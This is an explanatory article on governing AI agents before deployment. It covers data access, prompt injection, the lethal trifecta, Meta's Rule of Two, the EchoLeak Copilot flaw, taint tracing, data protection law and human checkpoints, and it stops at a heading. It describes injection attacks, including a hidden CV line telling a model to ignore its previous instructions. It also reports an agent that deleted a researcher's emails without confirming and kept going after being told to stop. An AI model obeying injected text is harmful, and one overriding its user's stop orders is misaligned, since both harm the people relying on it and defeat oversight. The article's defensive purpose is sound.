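# Risk governance for AI agents before deployment: data access, delegated decisions and readiness for production

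## What an AI agent is and why approving one is a new problem

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan several steps towards a goal and carry them out with tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system. Companies and governments already use agents to write and test code, look for security flaws, draft replies to customers and sort official correspondence. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to use, whether it built or bought the agent. Before the agent starts, someone at the deployer has to decide what it may read and do, and which mistakes the organisation can accept.

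Organisations have long experience of approving software and staff, which both resemble agents in some respects, but neither approval process fully suits an agent. A reviewer can find out what ordinary software will do because somebody wrote down the steps, so ordinary risk assessment expects a full list of the system's activities. An agent works out many of its steps only after it receives the task. The comparison with staff is closer. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that adopt agents, describes taking on an agent as similar in some ways to taking on an employee: the organisation assesses capabilities, assigns duties, grants access, arranges supervision and adjusts the job as trust develops. But an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to lose, so it lacks much of what keeps a new employee careful. The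 World Economic Forum also observed, in its work with member companies, that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what they should authorise it to do in a given setting.

There is no agreed definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The term "agentic AI" adds to the confusion because organisations define it differently. IMDA uses it for any system of one or more agents. So do the cyber security agencies of Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (the "Five Eyes" countries) in their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, generally reserves it for several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex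 task and pursue it over a long period (*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*). The choice of definition makes little difference to approval, since the World Economic Forum advises deployers to treat agents that work together as one system with one authorisation.

### The parts of an agent

The model is at the centre of an agent, taking in text and producing more text. IMDA describes the components around it. Instructions set out the agent's role and limits in ordinary language. Memory holds information from earlier in the task or from previous sessions. Tools connect the model to other systems so that it can write to a file, query a database or make a payment. Protocols are common standards for connecting agents to tools, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), or to each other, such as Agent2Agent. Controls limit what the agent can see and change, check its behaviour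 before, during or after an action, or make it wait for a person's approval. Logs record what the agent did so that somebody can reconstruct it afterwards. IMDA also counts planning and reasoning as a component, though this is mostly an ability the model gains in training.

The parts work in a loop. The model receives its instructions and the task, then outputs a request to use a particular tool with particular inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops the loop. Each turn can go wrong in different ways. IMDA's examples are a plan that contradicts what the user meant, a call to a tool that does not exist, and a call to the right tool with the wrong input.

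A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but a person reads its output and decides whether to act on it. That person is a safeguard, even if nobody planned it that way. If a chatbot gives the wrong bank account for a supplier, somebody still has to type the number into the payment system, whereas an agent with a payment tool can make the payment itself.

Ordinary automation has also acted without a person for decades, but people fix its steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses at least some of its own. The World Economic Forum suggests asking whether the organisation can define success without specifying every step. If it can describe the goal and the constraints but not the steps, an agent may be the right tool. If it can write out every step, however many there are, it has a case for a script, which is safer and easier to maintain. IMDA notes that most agents in companies combine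 fixed rules with some freedom to choose.

### Action-space and autonomy

A deployer can set an agent's action-space and its autonomy separately, though people often combine the two when they call an agent "powerful". The action-space is the set of actions the agent can take. The agent's tools and its permissions on those tools determine this set. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can also change the records, and an agent confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment where it cannot affect other systems) has a smaller one still. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, without a set procedure or human approval. It depends mainly on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved, which can range from approving every action to only reviewing the record later.

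IMDA illustrates the distinction with four versions of an agent for software engineering:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read any particular file; cannot write to files or reach the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
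| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes independently |

In the first mixed case, the agent can choose any file to read but cannot break the code, because it has no tool for changing it. In the second, the agent can change files under step-by-step approval. It can do damage, so its safety depends on the person who approves each step (or on the fixed procedure). A deployer worried about this second agent could remove a tool or add an approval, and these two remedies fail in different ways.

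Some tools enlarge the action space so much that no one can list every action in it. A "computer use" agent operates a computer and a browser by clicking, scrolling and typing, so it can do almost anything a person at that screen could. It can reach the payroll system without anyone building a connection, as long as the system has a web page and the agent's account can log in.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

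Suppose a company wants an agent to process 2,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent reads the shared mailbox where invoices arrive, looks up the supplier and the contract, matches each invoice to a purchase order, schedules the payment, and emails the supplier if something is missing.

The company hardly needs an agent for an invoice that matches its order exactly, since a script would do. An agent is useful for the other invoices, such as one for a partial delivery, one that cites an old contract, or one from a supplier that has merged with another and changed its name. Nobody can list every such case beforehand, so the agent has to choose whether to consult the contract, write to the supplier or let the payment go ahead.

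The agent's action space is large, since it can read confidential contracts, move money and write to outsiders in the company's name. The company still has to decide how much autonomy to give it. A clerk could approve every payment, only those above some amount, or none.

The example is plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that schedules payments seems unlikely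 to qualify, at least as the company first plans it.

### Risk, prompt injection and the kinds of harm

Risk combines the likelihood that something goes wrong with the impact if it does. If the invoice agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and mishandles one in 200, it makes ten errors a month. If it booked those ten invoices to the wrong department, a clerk can correct them in a morning, but if it sent ten payments to the wrong account, the money may be lost. The likelihood of error is the same in both cases, so an accuracy figure alone is not enough to decide whether to approve an agent.

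Limits and controls lower a risk's likelihood, its impact or both, but seldom bring either to zero. The risk that remains is the residual risk, which someone in the organisation must accept or refuse.

Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, and the residual risk it creates follows from the way language models work. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model complies.

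David C, who works on platform security at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 for security specialists who took this for an old problem, SQL injection. In that attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly built site runs them. Programmers learned to prevent it by separating commands from data, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the deployer's instructions and the stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to the real instructions, marking untrusted passages or screening for known attacks. David C doubts that these measures will ever fully solve the problem, and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language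 model.

This argument rests on the technology's design, and a different design could overturn it. It still held six months later, when Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem".

A successful injection may make a chatbot give a bad answer. For an agent, David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The invoice agent reads a mailbox that anyone with the address can write to. An attacker could hide a line of white text on a white page, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent reading it would have access to a payment tool.

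An attack is only one way for an agent to do harm, and plain error is another. IMDA sorts the bad outcomes into five kinds, each of which the invoice agent could produce:

- Erroneous actions are simple mistakes, such as an appointment on the wrong date. The invoice agent might take a credit note for an invoice and pay it.
- Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope. Company policy might require a manager's approval above a certain sum, and the agent might schedule the payment anyway.
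- Biased or unfair actions treat people or groups unequally without good reason. IMDA mentions the choice of vendors in procurement. An agent that queries invoices from foreign suppliers more often than others would also pay those suppliers later, and it could take months for anyone to notice.
- Data breaches expose or tamper with sensitive data. An email to one supplier might quote another supplier's prices. The agent might also overwrite a correct bank account number with a wrong one, a possibility that people tend to forget when they think of breaches only as leaks.
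- Disruption of connected systems covers anything from the deletion of a company's working code to a flood of requests that overwhelms another system. An invoice agent stuck in a loop could slow the purchasing database for everyone.

The kinds overlap, and the line of white text could lead to both an unauthorised payment and a corrupted supplier record. An error in one step can also cause errors in later ones. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. For the invoice agent, a wrong supplier record at the start would make the match, the payment and the email wrong too, and the agent might complete all three before a person could step in.

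### How organisations use agents now

The best picture of current practice comes from the OECD's September 2026 working paper *Agentic AI in organisations*, which is based on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) summarises the results. Interviewees reported using agents in software development, cyber security, office productivity, network planning, scientific research and public administration. None of the organisations reported deploying agents with unrestricted autonomy. They mostly use agents where the task has enough structure, somebody can check the outcome, and mistakes have limited consequences or can be reversed. Many have human checkpoints, where the agent must stop until a person has reviewed or approved the next step.

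PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the paper, adds that organisations commonly require human approval for actions they cannot undo, such as payments and data deletion. In customer support, the agent typically analyses the enquiry, searches internal documents and drafts a reply, which an employee corrects and sends. By these standards, the plan for the invoice agent is rather ambitious, since the agent would schedule payments and write to suppliers itself.

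The study relies on organisations' descriptions of their own practice. The researchers approached 74 organisations and held semi-structured interviews with the 25 that agreed in time. Nine of the 25 were Japanese, and 19 were private companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, which sell the technology and have every reason to present its use as careful. According to PyTorchKR, the paper acknowledges that it covers only organisations already working on agents and does not represent the world at large, that the answers vary in depth, and that the technology is changing quickly. It also acknowledges that it contains no quantitative measures or independent evaluation, and nobody counted how often a checkpoint stopped a bad action.

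The headline finding, that no organisation admits to having no limits on its agents, is also little help to a deployer deciding which limits are good enough. "Unrestricted" is an extreme, and even the freest of the four software engineering agents, which releases its own code, could have some restriction on it.

A survey supports the same conclusion, with a similar bias. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that almost 60% of the 500 large companies studied by the IT services firm Infosys and HfS Research said their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16% reported deployment across the whole enterprise. Infosys sells services in this market and was one of the OECD's 25 interviewees, so the two sources are not fully independent.

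Organisations that are cautious about autonomy may still examine the wrong thing before they approve an agent. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reviews the reports that 31 organisations filed under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Of these organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of the 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessments that go beyond the model to cover its tools, the data and memory it can access, the systems it connects to and the work it supports. Others may do this without reporting it. An assessment of the model alone would miss most of what makes the invoice agent risky, including the mailbox.

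## How broad data access creates risk

An agent with no permission to change anything can still cause serious harm if it can read a wide range of data. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, an agent's "reachable surface" includes the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send to. A deployer that reviews these separately can miss the risk, because most of it comes from how they connect.

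### How data moves through an agent

Suppose the invoice agent receives an invoice from a supplier that has just merged with another. It searches the mailbox for earlier correspondence, opens the contract, looks up the supplier's record and reads the purchase order. Each result is added to the model's context, the text the model takes in before it produces its next output. After four look-ups, the context holds an email from a stranger, confidential prices, a bank account number and the name of the employee who placed the order. The contract system checks its list of permitted people only when someone opens a contract, so the list doesn't restrict who can see the text once it is in the context.

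From there, any tool that writes or sends can pass the data on, most obviously in the email to the supplier, but also in a note in the purchasing database or a query to an outside company register. This can happen without an attacker, because the model may quote another supplier's price if it is in the context and looks relevant.

Memory can carry the data into later sessions, and IMDA counts it as a factor that raises the risk of access to sensitive data. The agent might note that one supplier gives a 4% discount for early payment, then retrieve the note a month later while writing to a competitor. Errors can persist too. Stakeholders told the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that a false item in an agent's memory would probably affect many decisions, whether the agent picked it up somewhere or invented it. Correcting it could be as simple as resetting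 some preferences or as hard as changing the model, according to *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's 2026 report on agents. An attacker could also plant a false item, which security specialists call memory poisoning.

When several agents work together, they create more copies of data because they often share context, memory and unfinished work. IMDA warns that sensitive data can then accidentally end up in a log or with a less secure agent.

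In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) distinguish seven states of information in such a system: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They argue that traditional data governance deals only with collected information, although each change of state raises new questions about accuracy, legal basis and retention. The list is their own working vocabulary, not an established standard, but it helps to find gaps. The company in the example probably has a rule about who may read a contract, but is less likely to have one about how long an agent may remember a price from it.

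### Why harmless files become sensitive together

An AI agent with broad data access can infer sensitive information from documents that reveal little individually. For example, a company might hold an invoice from a redundancy consultant, a calendar entry about the lease on its Leeds office, and a quotation for removal vans. Anyone who reads all three can guess that the office is about to close. An employee could make this connection, but would need to know where to look and have an afternoon to search. An agent that searches the mailbox, calendar and purchasing system can make it while answering an unrelated question.

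Combining personal information can create data that nobody collected. The ICO points out that agents can quickly infer new information about people, which may include "special category" data, such as facts about health, even when the agent's purpose has nothing to do with health. For example, an agent could infer something about an employee's health from a physiotherapist's invoice that names the employee and a record of that employee's absences.

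Old file permissions matter more once an AI assistant can search the files. Suppose a manager shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company for a meeting in 2019 and never restricted it again. This did little harm for years because nobody knew the file was there. An assistant that searches with each employee's own permissions will find it the first time somebody asks what their colleagues earn, without breaking any access rule. The deployer therefore has to correct these permissions before connecting the assistant, or exclude the affected folders from its search.

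New permissions are also often too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, though it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They advise never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

### The lethal trifecta

All of this can happen by accident. For deliberate theft, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

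- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

An attacker can use untrusted content to instruct an agent to collect private data and send it out through external communication. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks access to any one of the three. Each tool can look harmless when reviewed alone, so Willison worries about the Model Context Protocol, which encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A single tool can also have all three capabilities. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It could read comments that anyone could post, open private code and publish proposed changes.

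A reviewer who looks only for a tool named "send email" will miss other ways data can leave the system. A tool that requests a web address can put data into the request, so even loading an image or offering the user a link may be enough to leak it.

Willison shares David C's doubts about software that screens for malicious instructions. Some vendors advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which is too low for web security because an attacker can keep trying. Companies that sell AI products have usually fixed their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can't do that when customers combine tools themselves.

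The trifecta is useful for approval because a reviewer can apply it to a list of tools and data sources without running the model. But it doesn't account for how much private data an agent can read or how sensitive that data is. An agent that can read one supplier's address and an agent that can read the whole payroll both have "access to private data", although a theft from the payroll would be far worse. Many office tasks also need all three capabilities, so avoiding the combination can mean not building the agent.

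### Meta's Rule of Two

There is a larger gap, which Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges: the trifecta covers only the theft of data. An injected instruction that makes an agent delete records or pay a criminal doesn't need to send any private data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and includes these cases. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of the following properties within a session:

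- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state (by overwriting a record, for example) or communicates externally.

A session here means a stretch of work that begins with a fresh context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

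| What the agent may have | What the deployer restricts | Meta's example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs and sensitive access | Actions and outgoing messages | A travel assistant searches the web and knows the customer's details, but asks for confirmation before it books or pays |
| Untrusted inputs and freedom to act | Sensitive data and systems | A research assistant browses the web and fills in forms from a sandbox, without the user's logged-in accounts |
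| Sensitive access and freedom to act | Untrusted inputs | A coding agent changes internal systems, but reads only material that has passed a filter on who wrote it |

An agent can also switch pairs during a session. For example, it might browse the internet first and then gain access to internal systems, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally at that point.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram originally labelled the combination of untrusted inputs and freedom to act as "safe", although this pair can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive access" covers any system that matters, so an agent without it can write only to places such as a tight sandbox, where the damage is small. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's answer works, but it makes the rule harder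 to apply, because reviewers have to decide which systems matter and may reach different counts for the same agent.

The rule counts properties within one session, on the assumption that a fresh context is clean. Persistent memory can make that assumption false. If the agent reads a malicious email on Monday and saves a note about it, Tuesday's session can load the attacker's words without opening any email. A deployer that uses persistent memory should treat it as an untrusted input, unless something outside the model controls what goes into it.

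Meta acknowledges other limits. The rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and a design that satisfies it can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule is also poorly suited to background processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

### The invoice agent under both rules

The invoice agent has the complete trifecta because it reads confidential contracts, receives email from strangers and writes to outsiders. Removing its email tool might not fix this, since a payment usually has a reference field that also carries text to the recipient. With that field closed, the agent could still pay a false invoice. The trifecta does not cover this risk, but the Rule of Two does because a payment changes state.

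The company could try to restrict any of the three properties. It could accept invoices only from known suppliers, but an attacker may have taken over a known supplier's mailbox, and new suppliers would need another way to submit invoices. It can't remove the agent's access to sensitive data, because the agent has to compare invoices with contracts and orders. The remaining option is to restrict the agent's actions. The agent could draft emails and prepare payments, and a clerk could release them. At 2,000 invoices a month, the clerk would have about 95 payments to check each working day.

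Having a person approve the agent's final output also leaves part of the risk in place. OpenAI discusses an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply controls what the replies disclose, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another channel. OpenAI recommends limiting both what the agent reads and what it can send.

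### EchoLeak: an exposure in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's data. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it named EchoLeak. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an attacker could have stolen sensitive data by sending an email, without the recipient doing anything. Aim Security described this as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

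TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Copilot could reach emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, among other things. Copilot combined this access with exposure to email from outsiders and a way for data to leave. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Willison recognised this combination as the "lethal trifecta" and noted that Aim Security had reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January.

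Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft classified the flaw as critical. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and mentions no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. EchoLeak has no known victim, but it is evidence of what an attacker could have done.

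The Copilot flaw shows why ordinary permissions are not enough. A permission system checks whether an employee may open a file, which this employee could, but not whether a stranger's email should influence what the assistant does with the file afterwards. The researchers called such influence an "LLM Scope Violation". Microsoft fixed the flaw, but an assistant of this type still has to read both company documents and incoming mail to be useful. Customers could not have fixed Copilot themselves, but they could limit how much it was able to reach, and so how much the next flaw might expose.

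### Tracing where untrusted data can go

A reviewer can count an agent's properties to learn that a dangerous path may exist, then use taint tracing to help find it. The team marks every source that outsiders can write to as "tainted", then follows the data from those sources through the system and marks everything that data can influence.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency recommends taint tracing in an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the agency finalised the addendum on 17 June 2026 and that its measures are voluntary. *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, describes taint tracing as a complement to threat modelling, in which a team writes out the specific ways an attacker might compromise the system.

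For the invoice agent, the team would start with the mailbox. Opening an invoice taints the agent's context and everything the model produces afterwards, because the model can't reliably separate instructions from data. That includes the payment and the email to the supplier, which the company already knew about. But suppose the agent can also update contact details. An invoice arrives with a new telephone number, and the agent copies it into the supplier's record. A month later, a second email announces a new bank account. A careful clerk calls the number on file to confirm, and the attacker answers. The clerk trusted the number because it was in an internal record, even though it had come from outside the company.

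OpenAI advises teams to trace the path from low-trust input to a consequential effect and then identify the independent barrier that limits it. Here the barrier could be a database rule that prevents the agent from changing telephone numbers and bank details, whatever it has read.

Taint tracing still lacks practical detail. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) welcomed the method in its comments on the draft addendum but asked for more guidance. A single hostile email taints an agent's entire context, so an accurate map of a busy agent may have almost everything marked as tainted. Such a map can still show where barriers are needed, but it does little to rank the risks, and it becomes outdated as soon as someone adds a tool.

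### Remedies and what they cost

#### Narrower retrieval

The simplest remedy is to limit what the agent can read. Software outside the model could use the supplier's number to select one contract and one order, so the agent never searches the whole contract archive. This protects the other suppliers' prices even if an injection succeeds. But if a supplier has merged and its contract is still under the old name, the agent can't find it and has to pass the invoice to a person.

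The people the ICO consulted disagreed about this trade-off. Many wanted organisations to choose in advance what an agent may access, and some suggested widening access as the system proves reliable. Others preferred to start with broader access, because context helps an agent perform better. But more data does not always improve results. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires, told IMDA that the agent gave inaccurate answers when it consulted expired documents. The company reorganised its sources so that the agent used only current, relevant documents. It gives no figures for the improvement, but its account suggests that narrower retrieval can sometimes help accuracy as well as security.

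The pharmaceutical company MSD limits how data can be combined across systems. By default, agents built into a vendor's software may work only within that vendor's products. This is somewhat less convenient, because a task that spans two platforms needs another solution.

OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push users towards less governed alternatives. An employee who can't get an answer from the approved agent may paste a contract into a personal chatbot account.

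#### Separate agents

A deployer can also divide the work so that no agent has every kind of access. One agent could read the mailbox and fill in a form with the invoice number, the amount and the order number. Another could see the contracts and prepare the payment, but receive only the form from the first agent. IMDA recommends fixed formats like this for communication between agents, because free text can carry unintended instructions. It also advises limiting the memory that agents share.

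The company wanted an agent to handle unusual invoices, but a form has no room for a supplier's explanation of why half of the delivery is late. The company could add a field for partial deliveries, then one for credit notes, but it would gradually be writing the script it had hoped to avoid. The division also doesn't stop an attacker who sends a plausible false invoice, because the form accepts a false amount. The ICO also notes that using several specialised agents can make it harder to understand what data a system uses and where it makes decisions.

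Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in the US and Singapore, separates its internal agents from a public one. Its internal system, L3, has 26 agents that work around the clock in almost every part of the company, with access to as much information as possible. L3 can warn the engineers, for example, that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. The company also built Howard, a public agent that answers questions about L3 and the company. It judged that outsiders might compromise Howard, so it gave Howard a separate memory with a special dataset. Employees check outsiders' messages before Howard receives them, and the company has instructed Howard not to disclose sensitive information.

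The separate memory is probably the most valuable of these measures, since Howard can't reveal what it never received. But L3's agents choose the dataset, so the protection depends on a model correctly identifying what is sensitive. Employees' checks are slow, and the company expects to drop them as Howard improves. L3 still holds almost everything the company knows in one place, and it would be badly exposed if any of its agents read hostile text from outside.

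#### Short memory

The invoice agent could start each invoice with an empty context and keep no notes. The company would record the outcome in an ordinary database, in fields with known owners and deletion dates. An injected instruction would then not carry over to later invoices through the agent's memory, and the agent would not still hold one supplier's prices when it wrote to another. But if a supplier always sent its credit notes late, the agent would not retain that fact, and would query the same discrepancy every month unless a person added it to the supplier's record.

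#### Keeping sensitive fields out of the context

The most thorough protection is to let the agent work without seeing the sensitive values. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy infrastructure company, describes a payroll agent of this kind in the Singapore framework. The agent's monthly cycle includes calculating salaries, validating expense claims and paying staff. Identity numbers, salaries and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that other software can't read, and all the sensitive calculations happen there. The agent receives only reference codes for employees and general reasons for any problem.

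Before each cycle, the director of human resources issues a digital credential that defines which records the agent may use, which expense rules apply and how much the agent may transfer in total. The protected hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and records each step in a log designed to reveal tampering.

Terminal 3 concludes that the risk of leaking sensitive data from the agent's context is "eliminated by design". That is plausible for fields that never enter the context, but somebody still has to decide which fields are sensitive, and an expense claim from a clinic may reveal more than a salary. A wrong payment below the maximum would also pass the check on the total. Terminal 3 and Stability Solutions are both describing their own systems. Terminal 3 is in the business of private data processing, and Howard exists partly to show off L3. Neither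 account includes test results or a count of failures, so the cases illustrate possible designs but are weak evidence of how well those designs work.

The invoice agent could use the same idea without special hardware. It would refer to a supplier by a code, and the payment tool would look up the bank account itself. The agent would then have no place to enter the new bank details from the line of white text. Ordinary software could compare the account on the invoice with the one on file and show the agent only whether they match. The company would have to build that comparison and keep a separate procedure for suppliers that really have changed banks.

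### What data protection law asks beforehand

Some of these limits are legal duties when the agent handles information about people, as the invoice agent does. A freelance supplier's invoice may contain a home address and personal bank details, and a clinic's invoice may name the employee it treated.

The ICO's January 2026 report on agents presents its early thinking and is expressly not guidance, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. But the duties it discusses already exist in UK data protection law.

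Purpose limitation requires deployers to have and communicate a clear purpose for using personal information. This is awkward for agents, whose appeal is that they can do many things. Data Protection Report (2026), another legal blog, relays the ICO's concern that organisations might set purposes too broadly or give agents unfettered access. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises setting a specific purpose for each processing activity. "Processing supplier invoices" would be a reasonable start, whereas "supporting the finance team" could cover almost any task. The ICO also foresees agents reusing information collected for another purpose. For example, the invoice agent might search staff calendars to find out why a manager had not approved an order.

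Under the data minimisation principle in the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal information must be adequate, relevant and limited to what its purpose requires. The ICO says this means an organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. It acknowledges the objection that agents with little data can do much less, but still expects organisations to develop tools for managing access. It compares this with the security principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task needs. Security and privacy teams can therefore ask for the same list of data sources, with the reason the agent needs each one.

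If the deployment is likely to put people's information at high risk, the organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment. It must consider these obligations before processing begins, so the assessment should come before approval. Lewis Silkin suggests updating standard assessment templates to cover an agent's autonomy, its wider access, any human involvement and the chance that it will infer special category data. If an agent could infer such data, the ICO expects the organisation to have a valid legal basis and tell people about the possibility, or to consider technical measures to restrict such inferences. Further rules apply when an agent makes significant decisions about people.

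An invoice agent that sees only company names and order numbers may not need a full assessment. The case for one is much stronger if the agent reads clinic invoices alongside staff absences, though the company could avoid most of that risk by sending those invoices to a person instead. The assessment should also cover the agent's logs. OpenAI notes that prompts and context can help explain what an agent did but may create privacy obligations, and it recommends keeping the details of each decision while minimising the content. If the log stores every invoice in full, the company has a second copy of them to protect and eventually delete.

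## Who decides when an agent acts, and whether human oversight works

Even when a clerk has to release every payment, an invoice agent makes several decisions before it asks for approval. It chooses which contract applies, judges whether a partial delivery explains a lower amount, and picks the facts to show the clerk. If it used an expired contract, the clerk would see a supplier's name, an amount and a note that the invoice matches the contract, and would have no reason to refuse.

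An agent can also choose which options to offer and when to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops work on its own initiative. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in only 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. These percentages are rough because Claude itself classified the reasons. The user decides among the approaches the agent lists, but may never consider one it left out.

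Refusing an agent's requests may not be enough to control what it does. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests, and the agent then continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent had stayed within the boundary set by those refusals.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind use two terms from earlier research to describe this loss of control. A "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking them over, and the researchers expect reviewers to develop one towards an agent's suggestions. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who has little control over the outcome but is there to take the blame. The clerk who released the payment under the expired contract could end up in that position,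 since the clerk's name would be beside the approval in the log.

### Five roles for the user

A deployer can choose how much decision-making to hand to an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step. The essay distinguishes five roles for the user, based on what the user controls.

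| User's role | What the user still decides | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The plan and every judgement; the agent acts only on request | The clerk processes the invoice and asks the agent to find the contract |
| Collaborator | Who does which part; the user can edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any time | The clerk keeps the disputed invoices and corrects the agent's matches on the others |
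| Consultant | Preferences and direction; the user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may not be able to take over | The agent asks how to treat a partial delivery, then does the work |
| Approver | Which actions need approval, then yes or no to each; the user also helps when the agent is stuck | The clerk releases or rejects prepared payments |
| Observer | Only whether to switch the agent off | The clerk reads the log and can stop everything |

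The change in a user's role from consultant to approver is easy to underestimate. In the essay's example, an agent researches and writes a report. It might ask a consultant what the report needs to achieve, but with an approver it would choose a format itself and ask for confirmation. The consultant is much more likely to raise something the agent hadn't considered.

The essay recommends the approver role for work with many low-stakes decisions. Payments fit that description poorly, so a clerk who only releases prepared payments needs other safeguards as well. The clerk's role can also differ by action. The same clerk could be an observer while the agent looks up contracts, a consultant on disputed deliveries and an approver for payments.

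### Where the agent should stop

IMDA recommends human checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions include changes to sensitive data and anything that could make the organisation liable. For the invoice agent, a change to a supplier's bank details belongs here.
- Irreversible actions include payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders.
- Atypical actions depart from the agent's normal work, such as opening a database it doesn't usually need. A supplier's first invoice, or one for three times the usual amount, would also count.
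- User-defined actions reflect how much risk a particular user will accept. The finance manager might want to see every payment above £10,000.

Atypical actions are the hardest to define in advance, because somebody has to decide what is normal and keep that definition current. For example, if an agent must stop for approval on the first invoice from each new supplier, a company that takes on 50 suppliers in a month will get 50 stops.

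Software outside the model should trigger the stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming and continued after the researcher told it to stop. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products let the agent ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. That may catch cases where the agent has low confidence, but an agent that applies an expired contract with high confidence won't ask. IMDA advises organisations to deny an action by default when no reviewer is available.

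### What an approval request should contain

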